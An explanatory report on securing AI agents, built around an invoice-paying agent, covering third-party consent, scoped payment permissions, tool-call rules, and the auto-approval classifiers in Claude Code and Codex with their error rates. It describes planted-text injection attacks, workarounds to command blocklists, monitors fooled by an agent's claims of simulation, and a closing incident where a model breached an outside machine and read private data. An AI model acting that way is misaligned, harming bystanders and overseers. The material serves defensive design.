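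The case for fewer, better prompts is that people respond very differently when the question changes. Anthropic's testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands. In Yan's study, people who were asked to approve every action blocked 60% of the unrequested ones, and in the study by Hossain and colleagues, those with the best prompt refused 76% of unsafe requests. Participants in the Yan and Hossain studies read descriptions of the actions in ordinary language and had no more than 18 decisions to make.

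They also contained far more bad requests (7 of 18 and 6 of 12) than real work does. People who keep meeting bad requests probably look harder for the next one. A manager who sees one forged invoice a year would probably do worse than 76%, though how much worse is unknown.

The evidence against asking about every routine action is strong, but it doesn't extend to an occasional question about a payment that the manager understands. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. It seems sensible for the invoice agent to stop asking before lookups but still ask before each payment, showing where the account number came from. Even then, the studies here give no evidence that the manager would catch every bad payment.

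### People who never agreed

The manager can agree only for herself and, within her job, for her company. Suppose a supplier's bookkeeper mentions in a covering note that a colleague is ill. The agent reads the note, sends it to the company that runs the model, and might save it for later runs. Neither the bookkeeper nor the colleague has agreed to this. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) points out that a principal can't consent on behalf of colleagues, family members or bystanders. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) calls this asymmetric consent, because one person switches the agent on and many others are affected.

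Even before agents, one person's consent could expose another person's data. *An assessment of the Commission's Proposal on Privacy and Electronic Communications* (2025) gives the example of Alice and Bob, who both let their email provider analyse their messages. When Alice writes to Bob about Carol, the provider learns a great deal about Carol, who has not consented. The EU's data protection supervisor proposed a rule that processing based on users' consent must not harm the rights of other people whose data appears in the messages.

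Asking everyone individually for consent would rarely be practical. *Who are you?* (2026) describes an AI imitation of a person based on their personal message archive, which involved 2,949 other people who hadn't explicitly consented. The paper proposes that messaging platforms handle consent, since they can notify the other person, respect a refusal for a particular conversation and cut off access later. Ordinary email has no single platform that could do this for everyone.

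People outside the run may also need a way to object after the agent has acted. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) found clearly visible effects on third parties in 30 of the artifacts it analysed, but those people rarely received notice or a way to challenge the action. If the invoice agent wrongly refuses to pay the chair supplier, the supplier needs to reach someone who can review the run and correct the mistake. Each of the agent's emails could identify the sender as software and name a person to contact, though this wouldn't amount to consent.

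## Limiting what the agent is able to do

The finance manager may have agreed to payments of up to €15,000 in total, to suppliers on file, until Friday evening. But if the agent uses her ordinary bank login, the bank will accept a transfer of €10,000 to any account on any day, because nobody has told the bank about her limits.

Let G be the set of actions that the agent's credentials allow, and M the set that its principal meant to allow. They can differ in two ways:

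```
in G but not in M:   the action goes through, although she never meant to allow it
in M but not in G:   the software refuses something she wanted
```

An agent's permissions may allow actions the user didn't intend. An agent that does only what the user intended never takes these actions, but a mistaken or manipulated agent can take any of them, which is why Google warns that excess permissions increase the damage an agent can do. Narrower credentials allow fewer unintended actions, but they may also block more of the intended ones, and nobody can list all the intended actions before the run.

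### The confused deputy

The programmer Norm Hardy described this problem in 1988, using an incident with a compiler, a program that translates other programs. The compiler had permission to write usage statistics to a protected folder, which also held the company's billing records. When a user told the compiler to save some output under the name of the billing file, it overwrote the bills. The user had no right to change that file, but the system checked only the compiler's rights. Hardy called such a program a confused deputy because it uses its own authority on behalf of someone who has less.

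The invoice agent is in the same position. The fraudster cannot access the company's bank account and so emails a program that can. The bank receives a well-formed request from the manager's login, and nothing in it shows that the payee came from the fraudster's email.

Hiding a password from the model should stop the model from revealing it, but the agent can still do everything the login allows. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports Meta's statement that its assistant Muse can use people's stored login details without seeing them.

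### A permission for one task

A narrower credential would cover only this week's job. It could work like this:

1. The manager signs in to the company's permission server and approves the terms. The agent can request a permission but can't issue one to itself.
2. The server signs the permission, so any later change to the terms makes the signature invalid. The harness stores it outside the model's context, because planted text could otherwise get the model to copy it into an email.
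3. When the model requests a payment, the harness attaches the permission to the tool call.
4. The payment tool checks the signature and compares every term with the request and the company's records. In the same operation it subtracts the amount from the remaining total, so two simultaneous payments can't spend the same money.
5. The permission ends when it expires, when its uses run out or when the manager revokes it.

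The check in step 4 belongs at a point that every payment has to pass. If the harness checked payments but the agent could also reach the bank by typing commands, the agent could get around the check. Rashidi describes ceLLMate, a system for browser agents based on the same reasoning. It checks the requests that the browser sends rather than the agent's clicks, because any change to a website's records has to reach the site through those requests.

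Revoking a permission takes effect immediately only if the payment tool checks with the server on every call. A tool that checks only the signature and expiry time is faster and keeps working when the server is down, but it will accept a revoked permission until it expires. If a permission lasts ten minutes and each step takes ten seconds, the agent could take another 60 steps before then.

Permissions can also last longer than the work that needed them. PORTICO, another system in Rashidi's survey, addresses this "lingering authority" by withdrawing each permission as soon as its subtask is complete.

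For the invoice agent, the permission might contain these terms:

```
1  holder:    invoice agent, Monday's run, for the finance manager
2  action:    send a transfer
3  target:    the account on file for the supplier named in the order
4  order:     delivered in full, and entered before Monday 09:00
5  amount:    exactly the amount due, up to €5,000
6  total:     €15,000
7  uses:      one per order, ten in all
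8  expires:   Friday 18:00
9  hand on:   no
```

The agent now proposes three payments.

| Proposed payment | Term it breaks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| €1,840 to the account ending 5531, for order 902 | None | The tool pays |
| €2,250 to the account ending 7702, for order 915 | Line 3, because the account on file ends 3318 | The tool refuses |
| €640 to the paper supplier's account on file, for an order that the agent created on Monday at 09:20 | Line 4, because the order is too new | The tool refuses |

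The tool blocks the fraudster's payment without having to detect the hidden sentence. As long as the company's records are right, a manipulated agent can use this permission only to pay up to €15,000 that the company already owes.

The third payment breaks only line 4. If nobody had thought of an agent creating its own orders, the payment would have gone through.

### Approving exactly one payment

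The manager may prefer to approve each payment herself. If the harness records her answer as a plain "yes", the agent could change the amount afterwards or use the same yes for the next invoice. To prevent this, the permission server can sign a fingerprint of the details, a short code that changes if any of them changes:

```
approval = sign( hash( pay, account 5531, €1,840, invoice 4417,
                       expires 17:00, one-time number 88213 ) )
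```

The payment tool recalculates the fingerprint from the request it receives and refuses the payment if the two fingerprints differ. It accepts each one-time number only once, so the agent can't reuse the approval. EU payment rules already require something similar for most online payments, where the code that confirms a payment is valid only for the amount and payee the customer saw.

Ordinary software should produce the description on the manager's screen from the same details used for the fingerprint. If the model wrote it, the screen could show a payment to 5531 while the fingerprint covered one to 7702. Even when the details match exactly, the account may no longer be the right one, so the tool should look it up again before paying.

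### Handing work to sub-agents

An agent with many invoices may start other agents, called sub-agents, and give each of them part of the work. Suppose it gives three sub-agents a copy of a permission for €15,000, and each copy has its own running total. Together they could spend €45,000. To prevent this, permissions have to shrink, or at least not grow, at each handover:

```
actions of each sub-agent          ⊆  actions of the agent that started it
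expiry of each sub-agent           ≤  expiry of the agent that started it
sum of all sub-agents' budgets     ≤  what remains of that agent's budget
```

Most sub-agents need far less than these limits allow. One that extracts totals from invoices needs to read a single attachment and doesn't need to pay anyone.

A sub-agent that isn't allowed to make payments can still cause one by asking an agent that is. Text planted in an invoice might lead the mail-reading agent to write "please pay the account ending 7702", and the paying agent might comply because the message came from a colleague. Jing and colleagues attribute such failures to systems that trust messages between agents by default. SEAgent, which Rashidi also covers, treats this as a form of the confused deputy problem. It tracks interactions among agents and tools and applies access rules to those interactions.

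A simpler safeguard would allow an action only if every agent that passed on the request has permission for it. The request to pay 7702 would fail because the mail reader has no payment rights. But every legitimate payment request from the mail reader would fail too, and the company may have separated the two agents so that the reader wouldn't need those rights. It is better to follow the dual-LLM pattern and have the reader return only an order number, while the paying agent acts under the manager's permission.

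### Access tokens and the Model Context Protocol

Many online services already issue limited credentials through a standard called OAuth. To connect the agent to the order system, the manager signs in to an authorisation server, which displays the access requested for the agent. If she approves, the server issues an access token, a string of characters that the order system accepts in place of her password. She can later cancel the token without changing her password.

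A token comes with scopes, short labels such as "orders:read" or "payments:write". Scopes can allow a token to look up an order without allowing it to pay for one, but "payments:write" doesn't specify a payee or an amount. Rich Authorization Requests, an extension from 2023, lets software ask for permission to make a particular payment to a particular account, but only if both sides support it.

The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, uses OAuth for authorisation but makes it optional. A tool that runs as a program on the agent's computer takes its credentials from the computer's settings instead of using OAuth, and those settings may contain a full login.

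For tools on the web that use authorisation, the protocol protects well against one tool server using an agent's token at another. Each token is valid for a single tool server, which must reject tokens meant for other servers and must not pass on the ones it receives. If the invoice agent connects to a dishonest currency converter, the converter can't use the token it receives from the agent to make payments.

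The protocol also tells software to request only the scopes it needs. If a later call needs more, the server refuses it and lists the missing scopes. The agent's software should then ask for a new token:

```
new scopes = scopes requested so far ∪ scopes needed now
```

This keeps the agent from losing access it will need again. But an agent that starts by reading orders and later needs supplier records, payments and email will end up with a token for all four, even if its remaining steps only read orders. PORTICO instead withdraws permissions as subtasks end.

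When software acting for a user lacks a scope it needs, it should normally request it. Each refusal can therefore become another question for the manager, who may already be approving requests without reading them. But the protocol tells software to stop after a few attempts.

*Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) describes six refinements in the July release, which mostly clarify how to apply established OAuth practice. For example, credentials from one authorisation server must not work at another. The release also explains how software can request a refresh token, which lets it obtain new access tokens after the old ones expire. This suits an agent that works for days, but it means the agent's authority no longer ends when an access token expires. To end that authority, the manager also has to cancel the refresh token.

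### Proving whom an agent acts for

If the agent uses the manager's login, the bank's records will show her name whether she or the agent sent a payment. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South et al., 2025) proposes separate credentials for the user and the agent, plus a delegation credential that links the two and sets out what the agent may do. A bank could then apply stricter limits to agents, and an auditor could tell which payments the manager made herself.

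Official standards are at an early stage. In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper on identity and authorisation for AI agents. The paper imposes no requirements and asks for comments on how to apply existing standards to agents.

Better identification wouldn't have stopped the fraudster's payment, because the agent was the manager's own and a bank that checked its credentials would have found them valid.

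### Rules for tool calls

A company also needs a way to write permissions for many different tools. Progent, which Shi and colleagues published in 2025, is a language for rules about which tools an agent may call and with what values. A simplified rule for the invoice agent's email tool might be:

```
allow  send_email  if the recipient is a supplier on file
                   and the email has no attachment
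block  every other email
```

Software checks each tool call against the rules before it runs, without consulting a language model. Shi and colleagues report that with suitable rules, no attacks succeeded on AgentDojo and two other benchmarks, and the agents remained about as useful. Rashidi reports a similar result for the Open Agent Passport, which also checks calls before they run. A strict policy reduced attackers' success rate from 74.6% to zero, assuming nobody had compromised the checking software.

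An attack success rate of zero is less impressive for rules than for a model, because a policy that blocked every call would also score zero, so it has to be read alongside the share of ordinary tasks that the agent still completes. But rules have an important advantage against attackers who adapt. Rewording an email may eventually get an attack past a model, but no wording will get a forbidden call past a correctly written rule, so the attacker has to find a harmful action that the rules allow.

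Rules that only list what is forbidden are easy to get around. A rule that blocks the usual delete command doesn't stop a short program from deleting the same files. ShellSieve, a test that Rashidi describes, had a language model invent ways around 1,709 lists of forbidden commands from GitHub, then tried these workarounds in an isolated environment. Between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists were vulnerable, depending on the type of workaround. Rules that list what is allowed and block everything else avoid this problem but lead to more refusals.

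### Fixed rules or new rules for each task

A developer can write one set of rules for all runs. Staff can review and test these rules in advance, but the rules have to allow every task the agent might get. For example, the rules could restrict payments to suppliers on file, but not to the invoices the manager had in mind this week.

Alternatively, a model can write new rules for each task based on the manager's instruction. Google recommends adapting permissions to the user's request, using only trusted context. The context must be trusted because, if the model revised the rules after reading the mail, the fraudster's sentence could lead it to allow the account ending 7702. A model can also misinterpret an honest instruction, and the manager probably won't check rules written in an unfamiliar notation. Shi and colleagues also tested model-written rules and found them effective, though benchmark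 instructions are probably clearer than many real ones.

A company can combine the two approaches:

```
allowed = allowed by the fixed rules  AND  allowed by the rules for this task
```

If the model's rules are too loose, the fixed rules still apply. If they are too strict, the tool rejects a legitimate payment and the agent has to ask the manager. Using both sets of rules seems better than using either alone, since the model's mistakes can never let the agent do more than the developer allowed.

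Developers also make mistakes when writing the rules, and Rashidi found that none of the enforcement systems in the survey deals with these errors. They can be hard to spot. For example, line 3 of the invoice agent's permission depends on the supplier database. If a separate rule lets the agent update supplier records, the agent can enter 7702 as the chair supplier's account and then pay it, and the rules will allow both actions. The agent should not be able to change the records that its own permission relies on.

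### When the owner of a website objects

The manager can give the agent only the rights she has. If the chair supplier sends its invoices through a billing website, she can let the agent use her account there, but the supplier may not want agents on its site.

Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025 over this kind of conflict. Perplexity's browser, Comet, includes an agent called the Assistant that can shop on Amazon through a customer's account. Amazon's terms require agents to identify themselves and to stay on the public parts of its site, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). Amazon alleged that the Assistant did neither.

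On 9 March 2026 a district court barred the Assistant from Amazon customers' accounts. It found that Amazon would probably win under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, because Amazon hadn't authorised the access, even though its customers had. An earlier case supported this view. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), an appeals court held in 2016 that Facebook could withdraw another company's access to its systems even though users had willingly shared their login details.

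The same appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, paused the order a week later and cancelled it on 4 August. Its reasoning depended on what it means to access a computer. The law applies to a person who intentionally does so without authorisation, and the court held that the Assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*).

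The remaining question was whether the customer or Perplexity had used the tool to access Amazon. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) describes the technical facts that decided it. Comet runs on the customer's computer. The Assistant sends screenshots from there to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions, and the customer's browser then communicates with Amazon. The court concluded that the customer was the one accessing Amazon's computers.

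The court decided only that Amazon would probably lose this claim against Perplexity, not that a customer's permission overrides Amazon's objection. It noted that Amazon can still regulate its customers' access through its terms of service. In a comment on McCarthy's article, Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, asks whether Amazon could now sue the customers themselves. The judges were also uneasy that Amazon's reading of the law could have exposed ordinary users to criminal liability.

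Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) points out that the outcome could be different for another agent if the AI company had more control over it or if the company's servers contacted the website directly. An AI company whose invoice agent runs on its own servers and logs in to the supplier's website from there would therefore have a weaker case than Comet's maker.

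Amazon asked for a rehearing. It argued that website owners are best placed to protect their systems from harmful agents, according to a summary by MLex (2026). That is a reasonable argument for security measures, but Amazon had little evidence of harm in this case, and the court found its security concerns unconvincing. Amazon's other main complaint was that the Assistant might not choose the best product or price, which would mostly hurt the customers who chose to use it. The court also thought a ban "would impair consumer choice", as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports. On 10 September, the court rejected Amazon's request and left the August ruling in place.

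The case has since returned to the district court. On 21 September, according to Constantin, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. The August ruling was limited to the facts then before the court, so new evidence about how Comet works could still change the result. On the evening of 20 September, Amazon had begun blocking Meta's Muse after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. Muse users saw a message that an unauthorised agent was violating terms they had accepted.

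An invoice agent that gets such a message from the supplier's website should stop and tell the manager. Her permission to use the account doesn't mean the supplier allows agents, and if the agent finds another way in, it could put her in breach of the supplier's terms.

### Permitted actions with the wrong purpose

Suppose the chair supplier adds a line to its invoice asking the agent to confirm current market prices, and the agent replies with what the company pays a rival supplier for chairs. The email rule allows this because the recipient is a supplier on file and the email has no attachment. The company could require standard wording for all emails, but then the agent couldn't answer ordinary questions from suppliers.

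Payments have the same weakness. The manager may be withholding €2,250 from the chair supplier because half the chairs arrived broken. If the order system shows only that the chairs were delivered, a payment to the correct account satisfies every term of the permission. Transfers also usually have a reference field for a short message. The permission doesn't restrict this field, so a manipulated agent could use it to send confidential figures to a supplier.

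The company can add a condition for each of these cases once someone thinks of it. But the payment tool only checks a request against the permission and the company's records, and neither contains the reason for the request. If the same payment would serve the manager's purpose in one run and defeat it in another, and the records are identical, the tool has to allow both payments or refuse both.

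Limiting what an agent can do matters for overeager agents as well as manipulated ones. Rashidi found no access-control paper in the survey that addressed benign actions beyond the user's request, although agents took such actions at rates of up to 17.1% under realistic prompting. The zero attack rates for the Open Agent Passport and Progent are therefore weak evidence of how many such actions their rules would stop.

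## Checking, stopping and undoing a run

While the agent works, a person or a second model can check whether a permitted action serves the manager's purpose. Any such check will sometimes fail, so a company also needs ways to limit a run, stop it and repair any damage.

### Where software can intervene

The loop from the first section has room for checks in four places:

```
 1  for step in 1..max_steps:
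 2      if limit_reached():  go to 11                    # between steps
 3      output = model(context)
 4      if output has no tool calls:  go to 11
 5      for call in output.tool_calls:
 6          if stop_requested():  go to 11               # before an action runs
 7          if approved(call):  result = execute(call)   # before an action runs
 8          else:  result = reason_for_refusal
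 9          log(call, result)
10          context.append(screen(result))               # before a result is read
11  review(log)                                          # after the run
```

In the invoice run, line 10 could flag the fraudster's hidden sentence, and line 7 could block the payment to the account ending 7702. Line 2 could end a run that had made too many payments. The money is gone by line 11, but a reviewer could still prevent the next loss.

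Claude Code's auto mode puts checks at lines 7 and 10. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode has been the built-in default on every plan since version 2.1.283. It was designed for coding, but the same structure would suit an agent that pays invoices.

### How auto mode checks a run

At line 10, software called a probe scans files, web pages and command output for text that looks like an attempt to take over the agent. If it finds any, it adds a warning for the model to treat the content as suspect and return to the user's request. The suspicious text still enters the context, so the model can follow it.

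At line 7, auto mode sorts tool calls into three groups:

- It allows tools that only read or search, along with narrow patterns that the user has approved in advance.
- It allows edits to files inside the project, because programmers can usually review and reverse them with version control.
- It sends everything else to a classifier, including shell commands, web requests and the creation of sub-agents.

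The classifier is a language model that works in two stages. In the first, it decides without reasoning whether to block an action, and it is instructed to block when in doubt. It moves to the second stage only if it decides to block, and then it reasons about the same input before deciding again. Most actions pass the first stage, so the slower second stage rarely runs.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or any tool results. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent can't use them to get an action approved, and the results so that text planted in them can't reach the classifier.

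A later case supports the first choice. Anthropic tested a different monitor on the run in which Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package, and the monitor flagged about 1% of the actions. When Anthropic removed the model's repeated statements that it was in a simulation, the monitor flagged about 50%.

Removing tool results can deprive the classifier of information it needs to check an action. In the invoice run, the classifier would receive the manager's instruction and a request to pay €2,250 to the account ending 7702. Without the supplier's record, which gives an account ending 3318, it couldn't detect the mismatch.

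Other designs accept the opposite risk. *StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model to judge each action using the full history, including tool results. The model cut the average attack success rate on two benchmarks by 77.3%, while the agents' performance on ordinary tasks fell by 2.8 percentage points. But the attacks weren't written to fool this model.

A third option is to give the checker selected facts from a source the attacker can't write to. Anthropic now does this for some commands that could discard unsaved work, by showing the classifier the current state of the repository. An invoice harness could itself look up the account on file and add it to the classifier's input.

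### How the classifier interprets consent

The classifier is instructed to treat anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. A request to "clean up my branches" doesn't authorise deleting a whole batch of them, and "can we fix this?" counts as a question, not as permission to act.

Work passed to a sub-agent needs extra checks, because the main agent's instruction appears to the sub-agent as if a user had written it. Auto mode checks the assignment before the sub-agent starts, and reviews what the sub-agent did before its results return to the main agent.

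*Ajar* (2026), a study of defences for agents, found that auto mode allowed every call tested when the instruction to make it came in the user's own message. This is reasonable if the user wrote the message, but it makes user messages a valuable target for attackers. The classifier is designed never to approve sending secrets or private code to outsiders, even when the user explicitly asks, so a user who wants to do so has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

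### Error rates in March 2026

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions when it described the design in March.

| Test set | Error measured | After the first stage | After both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 tool calls by Anthropic's staff | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Dangerous actions allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 invented attempts to leak data | Dangerous actions allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

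The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms but more than doubles the misses. In most of the missed cases that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but accepted consent that didn't cover the action. For example, after a user said "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), the agent overwrote the project's history.

The 17% is about nine of 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. The sample contains only actions that an employee refused or that someone flagged afterwards, so it omits any that nobody noticed. Anthropic also used its collection of overeager actions to tune the first stage and to decide what the classifier should receive, so the miss rate on new cases may be higher.

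### Why a refusal shouldn't end the run

A false-alarm rate of 0.4% sounds negligible, but a long run gives it many chances. If a run contains 200 checked actions and the errors are independent:

```
P(at least one false alarm) = 1 − (1 − 0.004)^200 ≈ 55%
```

If every refusal ended the run, more than half of such runs would fail for no good reason. Auto mode instead returns the refusal to the agent as a tool result, with the reason and an instruction to look for a safer method without working around the block. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in total, it hands control to a person. If the agent is running where nobody can answer, the program ends.

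The 55% figure is probably too high for ordinary sessions. Anthropic reports that at Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, about 10% of sessions included a refusal. If errors were independent, false alarms alone would produce that share after about 26 checked actions. Gusto's sessions may be shorter than 200 checked actions, or false alarms may cluster in a few of them.

If false alarms are independent, three in a row would occur in about one of every 80,000 runs with 200 checked actions each. The limit is therefore unlikely to interrupt honest work unless the agent keeps trying similar things. It protects less well against an agent that keeps attempting dangerous actions. If the classifier misses 17% of these actions independently, an agent that attempts three has a 43% chance of getting at least one through.

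### Comparison with manual approval

In the experiment that Anthropic published in August, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while the paid testers blocked 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved, and the testers refused only six that auto mode allowed. These commands were clearly dangerous, so the result is weak evidence of how well either would judge actions whose danger depends on what the user meant.

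A second comparison used real sessions from May and June 2026. All came from accounts that had agreed to share data, and Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged them. Anthropic had a model grade each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 2.4% of flagged auto mode sessions and 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval.

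People who choose auto mode may do different work from other users, since nobody assigned users to the two modes at random. The flagging could also distort the comparison. If the safety systems flag sessions where auto mode blocked an attempt, those harmless sessions would lower auto mode's percentage. Because the sample contains only flagged sessions, neither figure is the rate for ordinary use.

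Anthropic has a stake in the result, which is another reason to want outside replication, but the difference in the tester experiment is so large that replication seems unlikely to reverse it for obvious dangers. After testing with deliberate attacks led to changes in auto mode, its miss rate on such attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

### When the user hasn't stated the limits

Auto mode did much worse in independent tests with vague requests. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 tasks, such as cancelling old jobs on a shared computer where other people had similar jobs. Auto mode allowed 81% of the unsafe actions.

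Part of the cause was that file edits inside the project are exempt from the classifier's checks. These edits made up 93 of the 253 actions that changed something. When the usual command for removing an item was missing, agents often edited the file that listed the items. Of the actions it did check, the classifier missed 70% of the unsafe ones and blocked 32% of the safe ones. Ji and colleagues caution against comparing these rates with Anthropic's 17%, because they designed the tasks to be ambiguous.

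*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used the same tasks to find out why checkers fail. It recorded 143 out-of-scope actions by three coding agents. In 132 of them, the rule that made the action out of scope appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything a tool had returned, so the checker would have had to guess it.

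They then added a sentence to each request stating whose objects the agent could change and where, and had the checkers judge the same actions again.

| Product | Out-of-scope actions approved, before → after | Authorised actions blocked, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% → 8% | 42% → 2% |
| Codex | 92% → 20–26% | 10% → 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% → 20% | 29% → 2% |

Claude Code's figures come from only 24 out-of-scope actions, and three passes over the same 24 produced 13, 10 and 16 misses. The products also judged different actions, so readers can't use the table to rank them. But all three improved a lot, and both kinds of error fell. When the agents redid all the tasks with the added sentence, none proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs.

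Using a stronger model as the checker didn't consistently help. With Claude Opus 5.5 as the checker in Claude Code, misses fell from ten to one, but only because the model refused to answer every time it reached the second stage. Claude Code treats a missing answer as a block, so false alarms rose too.

Yang and colleagues took their added sentences from the benchmark's answer key, whereas a real user will forget some limits. The manager could still state the most important ones, such as "pay only the account on file, and don't create or change orders".

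### OpenAI's reviewer

OpenAI's Codex starts in a sandbox, a restricted area that the operating system enforces. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* says the agent can usually change files only in the current workspace and has no network access by default. A separate reviewer, Auto-review, judges requests to act outside the sandbox.

| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
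| Actions it reviews | Most actions other than reading and editing project files | Requests to leave the sandbox, and app tools that require approval |
| What the checker receives | User messages and tool calls | Those, the agent's visible messages and tool results |
| After repeated refusals | Asks a person after 3 in a row or 20 in total | Stops the agent's turn after 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 |

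OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes the Codex reviewer, which can run read-only checks of its own but rarely does. A user can overrule a refusal for one exact action, but the retry goes through review again.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the workload with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. The sandbox handles 9,280 of them without review. Of the other 720, the reviewer refuses seven, and the agent finds another way in four, so a person has to answer three questions instead of 720. On invented examples of overeager behaviour, the reviewer caught 90.3%. Anthropic's 83% comes from real cases, so the two figures don't show which reviewer is better.

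The sandbox protects the rest of the computer, but not the files inside the sandbox. If the agent deletes the only copy of a report in its workspace, no request reaches the reviewer.

For the invoice agent, Auto-review's main advantage is that it would receive the supplier's record and could notice the mismatch between 3318 and 7702. It would also receive the fraudster's explanation. Yang and colleagues' tests suggest that the extra information helps once the limits are clear. Under a common procedure with stated limits, adding tool results reduced misses from 9% to 2%. Yang and colleagues didn't test attacks on the checker, the risk that led Anthropic to leave tool results out.

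They also found that the Codex reviewer sometimes approved actions it had identified as unauthorised. In one test with stated limits, it rated 30 out-of-scope actions low for authorisation and medium for risk, then approved 16 of them, usually because the effects seemed small or reversible. A company that cares about permission as well as harm would need a stricter rule.

### Judging what a command did

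The same cleanup command might delete temporary files in one project and the source code in another, and its text wouldn't reveal which. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, built a system called Caper that runs the command first and judges it afterwards:

1. It saves a snapshot of the isolated environment in which the agent works.
2. It runs the command with the network disconnected and records which files it changed, which secrets it read and which connections it attempted.
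3. A language model compares a short report of these effects with the user's request.
4. If the model approves, Caper keeps the changes and shows the agent the output. Otherwise it restores the snapshot and explains the refusal.

On 682 programming tasks, 19.7% ended in harm without any checks, 14.8% with auto mode and 6.7% with Caper. When Caper ran inside Claude Code, which makes for a fairer comparison, the figure was 10.0%. (The researchers used an OpenAI model for the checking in both systems, so the result for auto mode may differ from that of the real product.)

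The clearest evidence comes from pairs of tasks with identical requests and commands, where a program hid something harmful in only one version. The same checking model blocked 61.8% of the harmless versions without the report of effects and 1.0% with it. Harm in the dangerous versions also fell with the report.

Caper can't try out a bank transfer this way, because restoring the snapshot wouldn't bring the money back. Its developers also haven't tested it against attackers who know how it works. A malicious program might detect the isolated environment and wait until later to act.

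### Limits on a run

Most test harnesses cap the number of steps, the running time or the computing cost. Wu and colleagues allowed 60 steps, and Ji and colleagues allowed ten minutes and $5. These caps stop an agent that is stuck in a loop, but they protect poorly against harm, because a single step can empty an account. The caps on the number and total value of the invoice agent's payments give better protection.

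Like a step limit, a payment cap that the harness checks only between steps can take effect too late:

```
checked between steps:         total paid < limit + most the agent can pay in one step
checked before each payment:   total paid ≤ limit
```

If the limit is €15,000 and one step can make three payments of up to €5,000 each, the first arrangement could let almost €30,000 leave the account. The permission for Monday's run avoids this because the payment tool keeps the running total.

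A cap can also stop a job partway through. The harness should then report which invoices the agent has and hasn't paid, so the manager can decide whether to raise the cap.

### What a rollback restores

Rollback means returning to an earlier state. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes the agent's context, which software can always cut back to an earlier point, from the outside world, where only some actions can be remedied.

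| What the agent did | What can undo it |
|---|---|
| Looked up an order | Nothing to undo |
| Changed a spreadsheet | Restoring a saved copy |
| Saved a false note about a supplier | Deleting the note and checking the decisions based on it |
| Created an order | Cancelling it, if nobody has acted on it yet |
| Paid a supplier | Asking for the money back |

Cancelling an order is a compensating action, a new action that offsets an earlier one. *POLAR* (2026) describes systems that plan a compensating action for each step and, if something fails, carry out these actions in reverse order. This works only for steps that have a compensating action.

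Restoring only the context can make matters worse. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that removing turns from the conversation doesn't undo file changes or requests already sent. The agent would continue from a record that no longer matches the world. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the context and the environment together, and keeps information from the abandoned attempt so the agent doesn't repeat it.

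Restoring a checkpoint doesn't undo an agent's actions in outside services. *ACRFence* (2026) describes an attack in which an agent pays Bob and then contacts a receipt service that Bob controls. The service returns a faulty response that crashes the agent. The harness restores a checkpoint from before the payment, and the model writes a new payment request with a different reference number, so the bank treats it as a second payment. None of the 12 agent frameworks surveyed ensured that such an action happens exactly once.

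The `pay_invoice` tool would refuse the second payment because the company's records show the invoice as paid. This works only if those records stay outside the checkpoint. If the harness restored them along with everything else, they would show the invoice as unpaid again.

The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) calls rollback the rarest capability in the systems it covers, and finds that undoing outside effects is rarer still. Delaying an action is often more practical than undoing it. For example, the harness could hold all payments until five o'clock and show the manager the list, so she could delete a mistaken payment before it goes out. The harness would then need to check each account again just before sending the money.

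### An agent with no working exit

In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 took part in a hacking exercise. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* names the testing company Irregular as the exercise's builder. The model accidentally gave its target the same network address as another machine, which made the target unreachable and the task impossible.

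The model recognised this and issued a command to abort. The command failed because of a configuration error in the harness. The model tried to abort seven more times during the run. Between attempts, it looked for other ways to reach the target, found an open route to the internet and got into an outside party's machine. There it used a password from a file to gain administrator access, collected more credentials, weakened the system's settings and read one person's private information. The run ended only when it used up its token budget.

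Anthropic considers this the least worrying of its four incidents from such exercises, largely because the model tried to stop. That ranking seems fair, although the model almost never considered that it might be harming outsiders. By the earlier formula for impossible tasks, w/(w + s), a harness that ignores attempts to stop is dangerous even with a fairly cautious agent. Because s is then zero, the chance of overstepping is 100% for any w above zero, unless a limit ends the run first.

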